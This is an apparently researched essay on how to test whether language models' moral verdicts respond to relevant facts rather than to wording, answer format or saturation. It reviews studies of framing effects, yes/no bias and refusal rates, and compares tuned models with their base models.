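A study that used the same 30 stories seems to contradict these results. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) report that irrelevant material can shift moral judgments by over 30%. They placed each story before a scenario and had the model choose between two actions. In the clear-cut scenarios, one action was obviously better, such as helping a hit-and-run victim instead of ignoring them. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the action that followed the moral rule in these scenarios.

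| Model | No story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The headline figure comes from one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, whose score fell about two-thirds as much with a neutral story, so it may have had trouble with any long passage before the question. The Qwen3-4B results are better evidence that emotional tone matters, because only the unpleasant stories lowered its score. GPT-4.1's score hardly changed.

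Much of the apparent conflict with MORPH-1K therefore comes from the choice of models. Kilov and colleagues tested recent, mostly large models and let them reason at length, while three of the four models in the distractor study were small and all four had to answer immediately. When Shaw and colleagues turned reasoning on, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

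The two studies also differ in what they measured: one looked at the considerations models list, and the other at their verdicts. In the nurse case, a model might list a patient at risk, a duty to finish the shift and a train to catch, and could still reach either verdict, depending on how much weight it gives each. An unpleasant story could change the weights without changing the list. A model could also list new considerations and still give its usual "no". To find out whether lists and verdicts diverge, an evaluator would have to collect both from the same models on the same cases.

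### Facts that should move the verdict

The context study by Sauter and Schirmer comes closer to testing content. Most models in it shifted by 5 to 15 percentage points. In one of its dilemmas, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. One variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and another makes the hostages the reader's own family. The full set has 302 dilemmas and 585 variants.

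People could disagree about whether these variants change the moral facts. The researchers tried to keep the outcomes fixed, so the added clause about innocent deaths mostly states what a reader could already guess. The screams make the suffering more vivid without adding to it. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter could regard all three shifts as framing effects.

Sauter and Schirmer also had no irrelevant changes for comparison, as they acknowledge. The variants that spelled out consequences or described suffering were 10 to 12 words longer on average than the originals, and all the variants were meant to push towards breaking the rule. If extra text made models more willing to break rules, the results would look much the same.

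The distractor study provides a partial control, because Shaw and colleagues used the larger set of ambiguous dilemmas from which these 302 came. Adding a neutral story to those dilemmas moved the four models by only about 1 to 4 points, and three of them moved towards keeping the rule. Extra text alone therefore probably doesn't explain shifts of 5 to 15 points in the other direction. A better control would add an irrelevant clause of the same length at the same place in each dilemma.

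Comparing models with people shows why averages are not enough. The 132 people surveyed shifted most when the person at risk was a relative or friend and least when the text spelled out the consequences. Most models did the opposite. Models and people also tended to shift on different dilemmas. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, but across dilemmas its shifts correlated with people's at only 0.28 to 0.50, depending on the type of variant. These figures are rough because the survey covered 20 dilemmas and most respondents were young Europeans.

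An older study, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), changed the consequences more forcefully. It gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which two values, such as truth and loyalty, conflict. After a model chose an action, the researchers added a bad outcome for that action and a good outcome for the alternative. GPT-4o changed its choice in only 5.6% of dilemmas. Four other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, changed theirs in 9–10%, and Qwen2-7B did so in 31.9%.

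Yuan and colleagues infer that larger models lean towards deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences. The results would also fit a model that gives the same answer regardless of the added text. The models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of the choices that stayed the same under every form of the question, which could reflect a principle or a habit of picking the more open option.

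The low rates are harder to interpret because changing the order of the options also changes some choices. Llama-3-70B changed its choice in 8.3% of dilemmas when the researchers only swapped the order of the two actions, and in barely more when they reversed the consequences. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swapping the order changed 3.9% of choices, so the consequences had a clearer effect, though still a small one.

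When the prompt stated that the other value was more important, GPT-4o switched its answer in 71.0% of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83.1%. Their answers were therefore not completely fixed, but following an instruction about values is different from weighing the facts of a case. The outcomes may also have been too weak to change the choice. Two language models wrote them, and stating that telling the truth could end a marriage adds little if the dilemma already implies it. A low switch rate would have been much more informative if humans had checked which outcomes ought to reverse the choice.

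### Refusals that depend on the request

Evaluators can apply the same design to refusals. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to write misleading replies to 80 claims, for example by attacking the person who made the claim or changing the subject. The claims ranged from "Argentina won the 2022 FIFA World Cup" to "The Earth is flat". Kanke also varied how the request introduced the task and collected 23,990 replies. The table gives refusal rates for the two models that often refused.

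| How the request was framed | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| User is running a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| User states an intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Model acts as a debate coach giving examples to students | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The claim made far less difference. Averaged over all models and requests, refusal rates ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% across claims. An evaluator who used only the campaign framing or only the coach framing would find GPT-5.5 perfectly consistent across all 80 claims, but its response under one framing was the opposite of its response under the other.

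The 11-point range understates how much the claim affected Claude's refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused anything, so including them roughly halves any variation in the average. Claude refused 54.3% of requests about true claims and 38.7% of those about contested ones. That difference makes some moral sense, since misleading people about an established fact is arguably worse than arguing unfairly about an open question, but it is much smaller than the effect of the framing.

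The framing is also morally relevant here. Someone who announces an intent to manipulate has given a good reason to refuse, and a teacher who wants examples of bad arguments has given a reason to help. Depending on the model, 89% to 99% of the replies to the coach request named the fallacy they contained, which fits the teaching purpose. The experiment can't show whether the models responded to that purpose or to words associated with it. Kanke notes that the framings changed the user's role, the stated intent and the format together. To separate them, an evaluator could have a campaign worker ask for labelled examples to train volunteers to spot dirty tricks, and have a debate coach ask for unlabelled ones to use against a real opponent. A model that responds to purpose should help the campaign worker and refuse the coach.

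Two other language models classified the replies. Their labels matched on 98.9% of refusals, but no one has checked them against human judgments.

### Whether the stable cases share a default verdict

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four models on everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither. Rewriting the disputes changed the models' verdicts 12.4% of the time, but this overall flip rate combines three kinds of rewriting with very different effects.

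| Change | Example | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cue | Adding that most people think the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint shift | Retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

The paper treats most of the surface flips as noise because the models' verdicts varied between runs on 8.3% of unaltered posts, but flips happen by chance less often than that. The 8.3% counts every post on which three runs were not unanimous, while a flip requires one new run to differ from the most common of those three verdicts. For a post with two plausible verdicts, the chance rate of flips is between a third and two-thirds of the rate of disagreement among the three runs. For GPT-4.1, that comes to roughly 1–3%. Surface edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts, so some of the edits probably had an effect.

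The persuasion cues mix framing with evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence against the narrator, which a model may reasonably take into account. Other cues added only the narrator's opinion of their own conduct. When narrators insisted they had done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts blaming them rose by 1.9 points, so these models were not simply agreeing with whoever told the story.

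Much of what looks like sensitivity to viewpoint may come from the format of the question. Retelling the posts in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, but a "first-person" rewrite changed 21.3%, even though the original posts were already in the first person and the rewrite mainly replaced Reddit slang with neutral language. The answer options changed along with the text, from Reddit's acronyms to plainer labels. On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of answers.

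An evaluator should check whether the stable verdicts are all the same before treating them as considered judgments. In this study, many of them blamed the other person. The models gave that verdict on 55.6% of the original posts, and only 8.9% of those verdicts flipped. Verdicts blaming the narrator flipped 29.8% of the time, those blaming both sides 50.6%, and those blaming nobody 54.0%, although the paper gives 30.2% for this last group in one place. Verdicts that changed mostly moved towards blaming the other person.

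Something about each post clearly influenced the models, because their verdicts flipped less often than random ones would. If a model ignored the posts and blamed the other person 55.6% of the time at random, its most common verdict would also look the most stable. But 44.4% of its "other person" verdicts would flip, compared with the 8.9% observed, and at least 55.6% of its verdicts against the narrator would flip, compared with the 29.8% observed.

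The remaining possibility, which one result suggests, is that the models side with the narrator unless a post gives them a strong reason not to. On a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, the models blamed the narrator 38.2% of the time when they had to pick a label. When they received only the post, with no instructions, that figure fell to 9.2%, and the replies mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model classified these replies, but it matched human readers well on whether a reply blamed the narrator.

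The forum's users decide that most people who post there are not in the wrong, so a model that usually gives the same verdict may be judging the posts correctly. Rewording the posts can't settle whether it is. An evaluator could take posts on which the model blamed the other person in every rewording, and change what happened so that the narrator was clearly at fault. If a narrator complains that a roommate shouted at her, the new version might add that she had just thrown away the roommate's medicine for fun. A model that still blames the roommate is relying on a default verdict.

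### When people disagree about which facts matter

A utilitarian and a strict believer in duty would expect different answers to the hostage dilemma. An evaluator who counts only one of those answers as sensitive to the moral facts is grading which moral theory the model follows rather than whether its answer responds to those facts.

Tests should first change facts that moral theories agree are relevant, which is possible even in this dilemma. Theories that disagree about killing the gang's leader agree that it matters whether the hostages are still alive and whether the gang has already released them. If a model ignores facts like these, no serious moral view explains its answers. Later tests can make changes whose relevance is contested, such as making the hostages the reader's family. Those results describe what the model treats as relevant, but they can't be scored as pass or fail.

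It also helps to write down, before running the test, which way each change should move the answer. Llama-3.2-3B's answers shifted a lot in the distractor study, and an evaluator who counted any shift as sensitivity would have rated the model highly. Written predictions also stop an evaluator from finding a principle afterwards to fit whatever the model did.

Predictions are especially useful when a model never responds to consequences. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such a model may be following a principle that excludes them. To test this hypothesis, the evaluator should vary facts that would still matter under that principle, such as consent, promises and who holds a duty. In one of the study's dilemmas, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife. Suppose a model always answers that she should urge him to confess. The table shows what three explanations predict when the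 evaluator adds a fact.

| Added fact | Weighs consequences | Follows a rule of honesty | Always picks the more open option |
|---|---|---|---|
| His wife is seriously ill, and the shock could kill her | No, or not yet | Yes | Yes |
| He confessed to her last week | No | No | Yes |
| The story was a mix-up and there was no affair | No | No | Yes |

The wife's illness separates a model that weighs consequences from the other two, but only the last two rows can distinguish a model that follows a rule of honesty from one that gives a fixed answer. A model that answers "yes" in the first row and "no" in the others has responded to the content, even though it ignored the consequences.

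## Telling stable judgment from framing effects hidden by extreme answers

Model B's answers about the nurse were saturated: its probabilities were so close to 0 that a framing effect could hardly show. Preference tuning makes saturation more likely because it pushes a model's probabilities toward 0 or 1. Saturation can also hide framing effects in a model with good judgment. A model that is certain, for sound reasons, that a nurse may not abandon a patient in danger will give the same answer however the question is worded, even if wording strongly affects its answers on harder cases.

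Huang's study of moral ratings from frontier models also measured framing effects in a way that accounts for saturation. Huang tested 23 configurations, which differ in the model and in how much reasoning was requested, on 20 dilemmas in 1,353,104 separate calls. Nineteen of the dilemmas come from the study by Cheung and colleagues that found models lean towards "no". In each dilemma, the option with better consequences conflicts with a moral rule. Several models refused to discuss two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results are based on the other 18.

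### Ratings as a yardstick

To know whether an answer is saturated, an evaluator has to know how far the case lies from the model's tie, the point where it rates the two options equally acceptable. Yes-or-no answers can't show this distance, because a model may answer "no" every time both to a case it rates slightly wrong and to one it rates extremely wrong. Ratings can, so Huang uses the stance, θ, the difference between a model's average ratings of the two options. At −1 the model completely favors the rule, at +1 it completely favors the consequences, and the tie is at 0.

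The ratings were stable across equivalent forms. In every configuration, the stances covered at least 1.35 points of the two-point scale, while the typical variation between equivalent forms was only 0.10 to 0.21. Asking one form repeatedly would have missed most of that variation. In the median configuration, differences between repeats of the same form explained just 9.8% of it, and 40% of the repeated questions got the same rating every time. Sampling a single wording many times can therefore make a stance look far more precise than it is.

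Different models are near a tie on different dilemmas. On one version of a dilemma about medicine, Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning had a stance of +0.03, almost a tie, while GPT-5.4-mini at high reasoning effort was at +0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was at −0.50. So a dilemma that tests one model's susceptibility to wording may be useless for testing another's.

Ratings can also collapse. Huang tested two small open models outside the main panel, and one of them, Nemotron-3-Nano, rated nearly everything close to the midpoint. Its stance varied by only 0.20 between forms, as little as some frontier models, but its stances across dilemmas had less than half the spread of any frontier configuration. The other model, Qwen3.6-35B, would have looked steady if tested only by repetition, since adding meaningless text to the prompt left its rating exactly the same on 69% of the forms,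 but its stance varied by 0.40 between forms.

Evaluators also cannot assume that results from yes-or-no questions will carry over to ratings. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* compared the two formats on value statements and on the sentiment of texts, and found that models gave negative judgments more often when they had only two options.

### Word, position, label and verdict

If a model tends to answer "no" to the question "Do you approve of this action? Answer yes or no", it may favour the word itself, whichever option comes last, or the negative verdict. Each of these tendencies produces the same answer.

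Huang starts with a flip pair that swaps "approve" for "oppose". Suppose a model says "yes" to "approve" in 30% of samples and "no" to "oppose" in 80%. Both answers count as support for the action. The average, 55%, is the symmetric part of the pair and estimates the model's stance. The difference, 30 − 80 = −50 points, is the antisymmetric part, which changes sign if the two frames are swapped. It measures the model's bias, here towards "no".

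The next step is to repeat the pair with the options printed as "no or yes". A pull towards the word "no" is unchanged, but a pull towards the last option now favours "yes". The effect of the word is half the sum of the biases measured in the two orders, and the effect of position is half their difference.

That still leaves the word "no" tied to the verdict it expresses. To separate them, Huang has the model answer with a letter. "A" means yes and "B" means no in half the prompts, and the meanings are swapped in the other half. Crossing the verb, the order and the label gives eight prompts per dilemma. A coherent model gives the affirmative verdict on half of these prompts, whatever it thinks of the action, because approving of an action means not opposing it. Verdict attachment is the share of affirmative verdicts minus the share of negative ones.

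The table shows four configurations without reasoning. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", the last option, the negative verdict or the letter B.

| Model | Bias with "yes or no" | Due to the word | Due to the position | Verdict attachment (A/B) | Label pull (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 | −0.32 |
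| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 | −0.12 |

Haiku's −0.74 means that it said "yes" to only about 13% of the questions across both verbs, where a coherent model would say it to half. Its preference for "no" came from the word and its position on the page, not from a tendency to reject everything, since its verdict attachment is close to zero when letters replace the words. Letters are not always neutral labels, however, and Opus 5 strongly preferred B.

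An earlier version of the study, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, found verdict attachment of about zero in every frontier model it covered. The current version tests more models, and GPT-5.6-Luna is a clear exception. Luna passes the ordinary flip test, with a bias of −0.08 and a margin of error that includes zero. But when it answered with letters, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, often both approving of an action and opposing it. Its verdict attachment was positive with all five sets of labels Huang tried.

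Luna leaned towards "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", so the evidence doesn't support the idea that a pull towards the word "no" cancels the pull towards agreement whenever Luna answers in words.

The result also depends on how the evaluator reverses the question. Huang ran a second version in which the two questions used the same verb but asked about opposite courses of action. Luna's verdict attachment on the A/B labels fell to +0.13, with a margin of error that includes zero, while its bias with "yes or no" grew from −0.08 to −0.35. So Luna passes one balanced test and fails another on the same dilemmas. The +0.42 is real, but it applies to questions about approving and opposing, and an evaluator shouldn't read it as a general tendency to agree.

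### How the same susceptibility can disappear

Averages like those in the table depend on the dilemmas. If a model is certain about every one of them, its average bias will be near zero however easily wording sways it elsewhere. To allow for this, Huang models the two frames of a flip pair as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where p is the probability that the model supports the option with better consequences, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

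The framing susceptibility m is in the same units as the stance. If m is 0.2, one frame is equivalent to raising the stance by 0.2, and the other to lowering it by 0.2. The width s sets how quickly the verdict changes as the stance crosses the tie. Without any framing effect, a model with s = 0.05 is decisive, going from 10% to 90% support over 0.22 on the stance scale. With s = 0.95, the same change would need about 4.2, more than twice the length of the scale.

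The four imagined cases below all have m = 0.2.

| Stance θ | Width s | Support in one frame | Support in the other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 99.99999% | 99.97% | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 99.3% | 4.7% | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 56.5% | 46.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 69.9% | 60.4% | 0.10 |

In the first row, an evaluator would need about 3,000 samples of the less favourable frame to expect one different answer. The second row shows the same model on a closer case, where the wording reverses its verdict. An evaluator who tested only cases like the first would call this model extremely stable.

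The last two rows show the other way a framing effect can be hidden. A model with a very wide transition gives a mix of "yes" and "no" answers on almost any case, and the wording changes that mix only slightly. Looking for closer cases doesn't help, because the gap is largest at an exact tie, where it equals 2σ(m/s) − 1, and even there it is only 0.10 for this model, compared with 0.96 for the decisive model. With 50 samples per frame, chance alone often produces a gap of 0.10.

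Saturation is less of an obstacle if the evaluator can read the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the two frames differ by 2m/s at every stance. In the first row, the log-odds are 16 and 8, although both probabilities round to 100%. Huang read such probabilities for the two small open models. The method suits models that answer at once, because when a model reasons first, the reasoning may already have determined the verdict before the answer begins.

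The extremes in the table are realistic. Huang's fitted widths ran from 0.03 to 0.95, although every call used the same sampling temperature.

### Three meanings of a near-zero bias

Three of Huang's configurations had almost no average bias on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, and the fits suggest a different explanation for each. The last row of the table converts Huang's estimate of m/s for the answer word into the gap it implies at an exact tie, with a 95% interval.

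| | GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias with "yes or no" | +0.012 | −0.025 | −0.040 |
| Dilemmas near the model's tie | 17 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Fitted width s | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Implied gap at a tie | −0.05 (−0.22 to +0.11) | −0.53 (−0.63 to 0) | −0.34 (−0.94 to +0.07) |

GPT-5.4-mini was robust to the answer word and its position. Nearly all the dilemmas were close enough to its tie for a framing effect to appear, and none did. Close cases don't cause a bias, but they allow an existing one to show, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which was near its tie on all 18 dilemmas and had a word bias of −0.70. However, the interval for GPT-5.4-mini allows a gap of up to 22 points at a tie, and the model had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with A/B labels.

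Gemini 3 Flash's small average hides a pull towards the word "no" and another towards the first option, which partly cancel when "yes" comes first. Saturation hides most of the remaining effect. The model's stance was +0.03 and +0.05 on two versions of the medicine dilemma, but all its other stances were at least 0.28 from zero. The two pulls are about 0.06 and 0.02 on the stance scale, so they are large, as Huang calls them, only relative to the model's very narrow transition. The fit implies that wording could shift Gemini's answers by half at an exact tie and by less than two points at a stance of 0.25. This account is tentative because only three dilemmas were near the model's tie.

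Opus 5's verdicts switch so abruptly that even seven dilemmas near the tie were not enough to determine the size of its framing effect. The data are compatible with both almost no gap at a tie and a nearly complete reversal.

Huang gives no cut-off for "near" the tie, and the counts can't reflect a fixed distance on the stance scale. GPT-5.4-mini's 17 close dilemmas must include at least one with a stance of 0.67 or more in either direction. That makes sense if "near" is relative to the width s, because a model with a wide transition still gives mixed answers at that distance. An evaluator copying the method should choose a cut-off in advance. One option is to count a case as near the tie if the model supports each side in at least 10% of samples, averaged over both frames.

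### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer format causes the bias, an evaluator can remove the bias by changing the format. One of Huang's free-text prompts told the model it must decide and asked for a single course of action, stated without yes, no or a letter. Two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then read each reply and recorded which option it chose, if either.

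Both judges gave the same committed verdict to 97.5% of the 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. When both considered a reply committed, they never disagreed about which side it took. More than half of the remaining 2.5% were replies to the vet dilemmas, which the Anthropic judge refused to classify, so most of the remainder was not hedging. Huang also read a deliberately difficult set of 120 replies without seeing the judges' labels. He and the judges almost always agreed on which side a committed reply took, but they agreed less often on whether a reply was committed.

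The verdicts also matched the ratings. Across dilemmas, the free-text stance correlated with θ at a median of 0.87, and no configuration fell below 0.77. A model that always took the same side could not produce that correlation, because its stance would not vary.

This is good evidence that current models can take sides on such dilemmas rather than merely hedge. Their choices vary with the dilemma in much the same way as their ratings. But the quoted prompt demanded a decision, so the 97.5% measures how often they commit when told to. The same models might still give a balanced list to a user who only asks what they think.

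### How far the fitted numbers carry

Fitted values of m and s would be most useful if they predicted a model's behaviour on new cases. Huang tested this once, with Haiku 4.5 and ten new dilemmas, and finalised the predictions before looking at any yes-or-no answers.

| | Predicted bias | Observed bias | Average bias on the original dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | −0.44 | −0.49 | −0.40 |
| Position | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

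The fit predicted the averages for the new dilemmas closely, but so did simply assuming they would match the averages for the old ones. That assumption was less accurate than the fit for the word and more accurate for the position. The fit predicted single dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, so it is better for diagnosing saturation than for forecasting a model's answer to a particular question.

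The fit also assumes a logistic curve and frames that push equally hard in opposite directions. Each estimate uses at most 18 dilemmas, which makes the intervals somewhat too narrow. In Huang's own simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on average. The dilemmas are familiar and may have appeared in the models' training data, which could make the ratings unusually steady.

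Huang also kept the text of every story fixed, so the study doesn't test which facts the models respond to.

### Testing near the tie

The matched cases from the nurse example can provide both the change in content and the close cases. Suppose a model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1 judges the nurse more leniently when the wording is formal and more strictly when it is chatty. A positive stance here means that leaving early is acceptable.

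| What happens when the nurse leaves | Stance | "Permissible", formal | "Permissible", chatty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her replacement has arrived and her manager agrees | +0.8 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| The tea is late | +0.5 | 99.9% | 95.3% | 4.7 |
| A painkiller is late | +0.1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 68 |
| An antibiotic is late | −0.3 | 26.9% | 0.7% | 26 |
| Nobody watches a patient who could stop breathing | −0.8 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 |

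The first and last cases show that the model responds to harm. An evaluator who compared wordings only on those two cases would also conclude that style doesn't affect its verdicts, but the late painkiller case shows that style can decide the verdict when a case is close.

To find such cases, the evaluator should first collect ratings of both options, using several scales and wordings, and raise or lower the stakes until the stance crosses zero. If the stance never crosses zero in a series, a larger pool may help, such as the 2,939 everyday disputes in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compared with Huang's 20 dilemmas. The evaluator has to repeat the search for each model, and should use separate samples to rate and test the cases so that cases do not look close merely by chance.

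The evaluator then asks about each case in both frames and both option orders. Some prompts should use neutral labels, and half of those should swap the labels' meanings, because an ordinary flip pair would have missed Luna's verdict attachment. The evaluator also collects free-text answers, with "no commitment" as a possible code, to check whether the verdict stays the same without labels. If the ratings and the free text agree but the yes-or-no answers differ, the answer format is the likely cause. If all three disagree, the evaluator has no stable stance to report.

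Plotting each case's bias against its stance is often enough, and it avoids relying on a fit to a few points. A framing effect of the kind Huang describes appears as a hump around zero stance that shrinks towards both ends. If the points stay flat across the middle, the evaluator can report that no effect appeared, along with the largest effect consistent with the data. Biases in opposite directions can also flatten the plot by cancelling out, so word, position and verdict each need a separate plot.

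The record should include the model's exact name, the date, the reasoning setting, and the reasoning the model actually used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls. The date matters because a model can change under the same name. Over seven weeks, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's order effect roughly halved while its yes-no bias stayed at −0.273.

If no case lies near the tie, the evaluator should report the result as "unresolved" and give the range of stances the test covered. The same applies if there are close cases but the estimate is still as wide as it was for Opus 5. For some topics this may be the best result available. Whether to torture an animal for fun shouldn't be a close case for any model, and a framing effect that never changes the verdict on such questions does little harm. The evaluator can report that the verdict held in every wording tested,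 but shouldn't use that to predict how the model will answer when the considerations are evenly balanced.

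## Comparing tuned models with their base models

Testing a tuned model on its own can show that it repeats an answer, but not whether tuning is the reason. If the developer has also released the base model, an evaluator can ask both models the same questions and see what changed.

Suppose a developer tunes one base model with two different recipes, and an evaluator asks all three models about the nurse who leaves early. The numbers are invented.

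| Probability of "permissible" | The tea is late | Nobody watches a patient who could stop breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65% | 35% |
| After recipe 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| After recipe 2 | 1% | 1% |

The two columns are enough to show that harm does not affect the answers of the model tuned with recipe 2. The base model's row shows a weak sensitivity to harm, which recipe 2 replaced with a default answer and recipe 1 strengthened. If the base model had also answered 1% both times, tuning would not be the cause of recipe 2's insensitivity to harm.

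### Running the comparison

Both models should get the same cases, wordings and option orders. They also need a prompt format that works for both, which is harder to arrange because a base model continues text and may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models multiple-choice survey questions with numbered options. On every set of questions, each model chose option 1 at least 94.9% of the time. Anyone who took these answers for opinions would see an almost perfectly consistent model, and might conclude that tuning had made it less consistent. Liu and colleagues left the base models' answers out of their analysis of values.

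A solved example in the prompt often fixes the problem. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave their base models the question "Is this a question?" with the answer "yes", and shuffled the order of the options. The tuned models didn't need the example, so the two groups got slightly different prompts. An example that always ends in "yes" might also encourage that answer. Giving both models the same two examples, one for each answer, would be safer.

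The evaluator should read the probabilities of the answer labels where possible, because a tuned model may never produce its less likely answer in a hundred samples. Checking the labels' total probability also helps. If "A" and "B" together have only 3%, the model was probably about to write something else, and the ratio between them means little. Samples are still necessary because label probabilities don't show hedges, refusals, or what a model would say after reasoning.

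Averaging a model's answers over option orders cancels out any preference for a position or letter, which can hide that preference. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 base and tuned models 25 questions from a US census survey. All the base models had a substantial bias towards or away from the label "A", and tuning did little to reduce it. When the researchers averaged over the possible orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly on every question, while the tuned models' answers were nearly even on some questions and lopsided on others.

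A model's answers can average out evenly across option orders because it is undecided in every order or because it always picks "A". With two options, a model that always picks "A" says "yes" 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other, which averages to 50%. The entropy within each order distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 bit for the undecided model and 0 for the model that always picks "A".

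Evaluations should also report entropy alongside any consistency score, because the Jensen-Shannon score is perfect whenever a model's probabilities stay the same, whether they are 55:45 or 99:1.

### Two older results that seem to conflict

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 687 clear moral scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones, using three question styles with the options in both orders. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But seven models, mostly the largest in their families, showed clear preferences even in the ambiguous scenarios, with splits of about 80:20 on average. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two versions of Claude were certain and consistent across question forms. Their choices correlated with one another at 0.75 or higher, so they weren't random.

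Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had caused these leanings. That is plausible, but their study couldn't test it because developers had fine-tuned all 28 models in some way. One of the seven, Flan-T5-XL, was fine-tuned only on academic tasks, so preference tuning can't be the whole explanation.

Moore and colleagues compared base models with tuned ones and found that the base models were generally more consistent. Their dataset has more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, written by GPT-4 and translated into up to four languages. To measure topic inconsistency, they compared a model's answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. The score is the average distance of the answer distributions from their common centre. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.46 if the model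 flips completely between "support" and "oppose".

| Topic inconsistency, US topics | Mean | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The tuned Llama 3 model scored about 0 on women's rights and 0.4 on euthanasia, while its base model scored about 0.1 and 0.2. Base models except Llama 3 also did better on paraphrases of a single question.

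High topic inconsistency isn't necessarily a fault. Someone can reasonably think that euthanasia is acceptable in rare cases and still oppose legalising it. A model that distinguishes between these questions will score worse than one that doesn't, so the measure counts sensitivity to content as well as instability. Paraphrases test invariance more cleanly because they change the wording but keep the question the same.

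### A possible reconciliation

Both results make sense if tuning mainly sharpens a model's answers. This is an inference, which neither study tested.

Suppose a base model answers two questions on each of two topics, and tuning raises its odds on every question to the 10th power. The scores in the table for these invented answers are square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with natural logarithms. This formula reproduces Moore and colleagues' maximum of 0.46.

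| | "Support", question 1 | "Support", question 2 | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close topic, base | 60% | 40% | 0.07 |
| Close topic, tuned | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.43 |
| Lopsided topic, base | 75% | 65% | 0.04 |
| Lopsided topic, tuned | 99.998% | 99.8% | 0.01 |

The base model scores as consistent on both topics because two fairly flat distributions can't differ much. After sharpening, the model's answers are almost perfectly consistent on the lopsided topic but flip on the close one. Its inconsistency is higher on average and has a much wider range, as with Llama 3. The sharpened model is also certain on every question, like the large models in Scherrer and colleagues' study. It would look consistent in that study as long as changing the question form didn't push its answers across the 50% line.

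Llama 3's exception on paraphrases may have the same cause. A paraphrase usually changes an answer less than a switch from morality to law does, so fewer pairs of answers fall on opposite sides of 50%. A sharpened model could therefore be more consistent than its base model across paraphrases but less consistent across topics.

The even averages in the census survey fit this account if they reflect indecision rather than a habit of picking "A". Moore and colleagues shuffled the options, so a model that always picked the same position would have kept changing its answer between paraphrases. Most of their base models were nevertheless more consistent across paraphrases than the tuned versions, which makes indecision more likely for those base models.

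Scherrer and colleagues also found open models that were consistent but uncertain, which their developers had tuned on academic tasks rather than on preferences. One would expect this pattern from models with flat distributions. These results need some care because the researchers assigned a probability of 50% whenever a model gave no valid answer to a question form. A model that never gave a valid answer would therefore look both uncertain and perfectly consistent.

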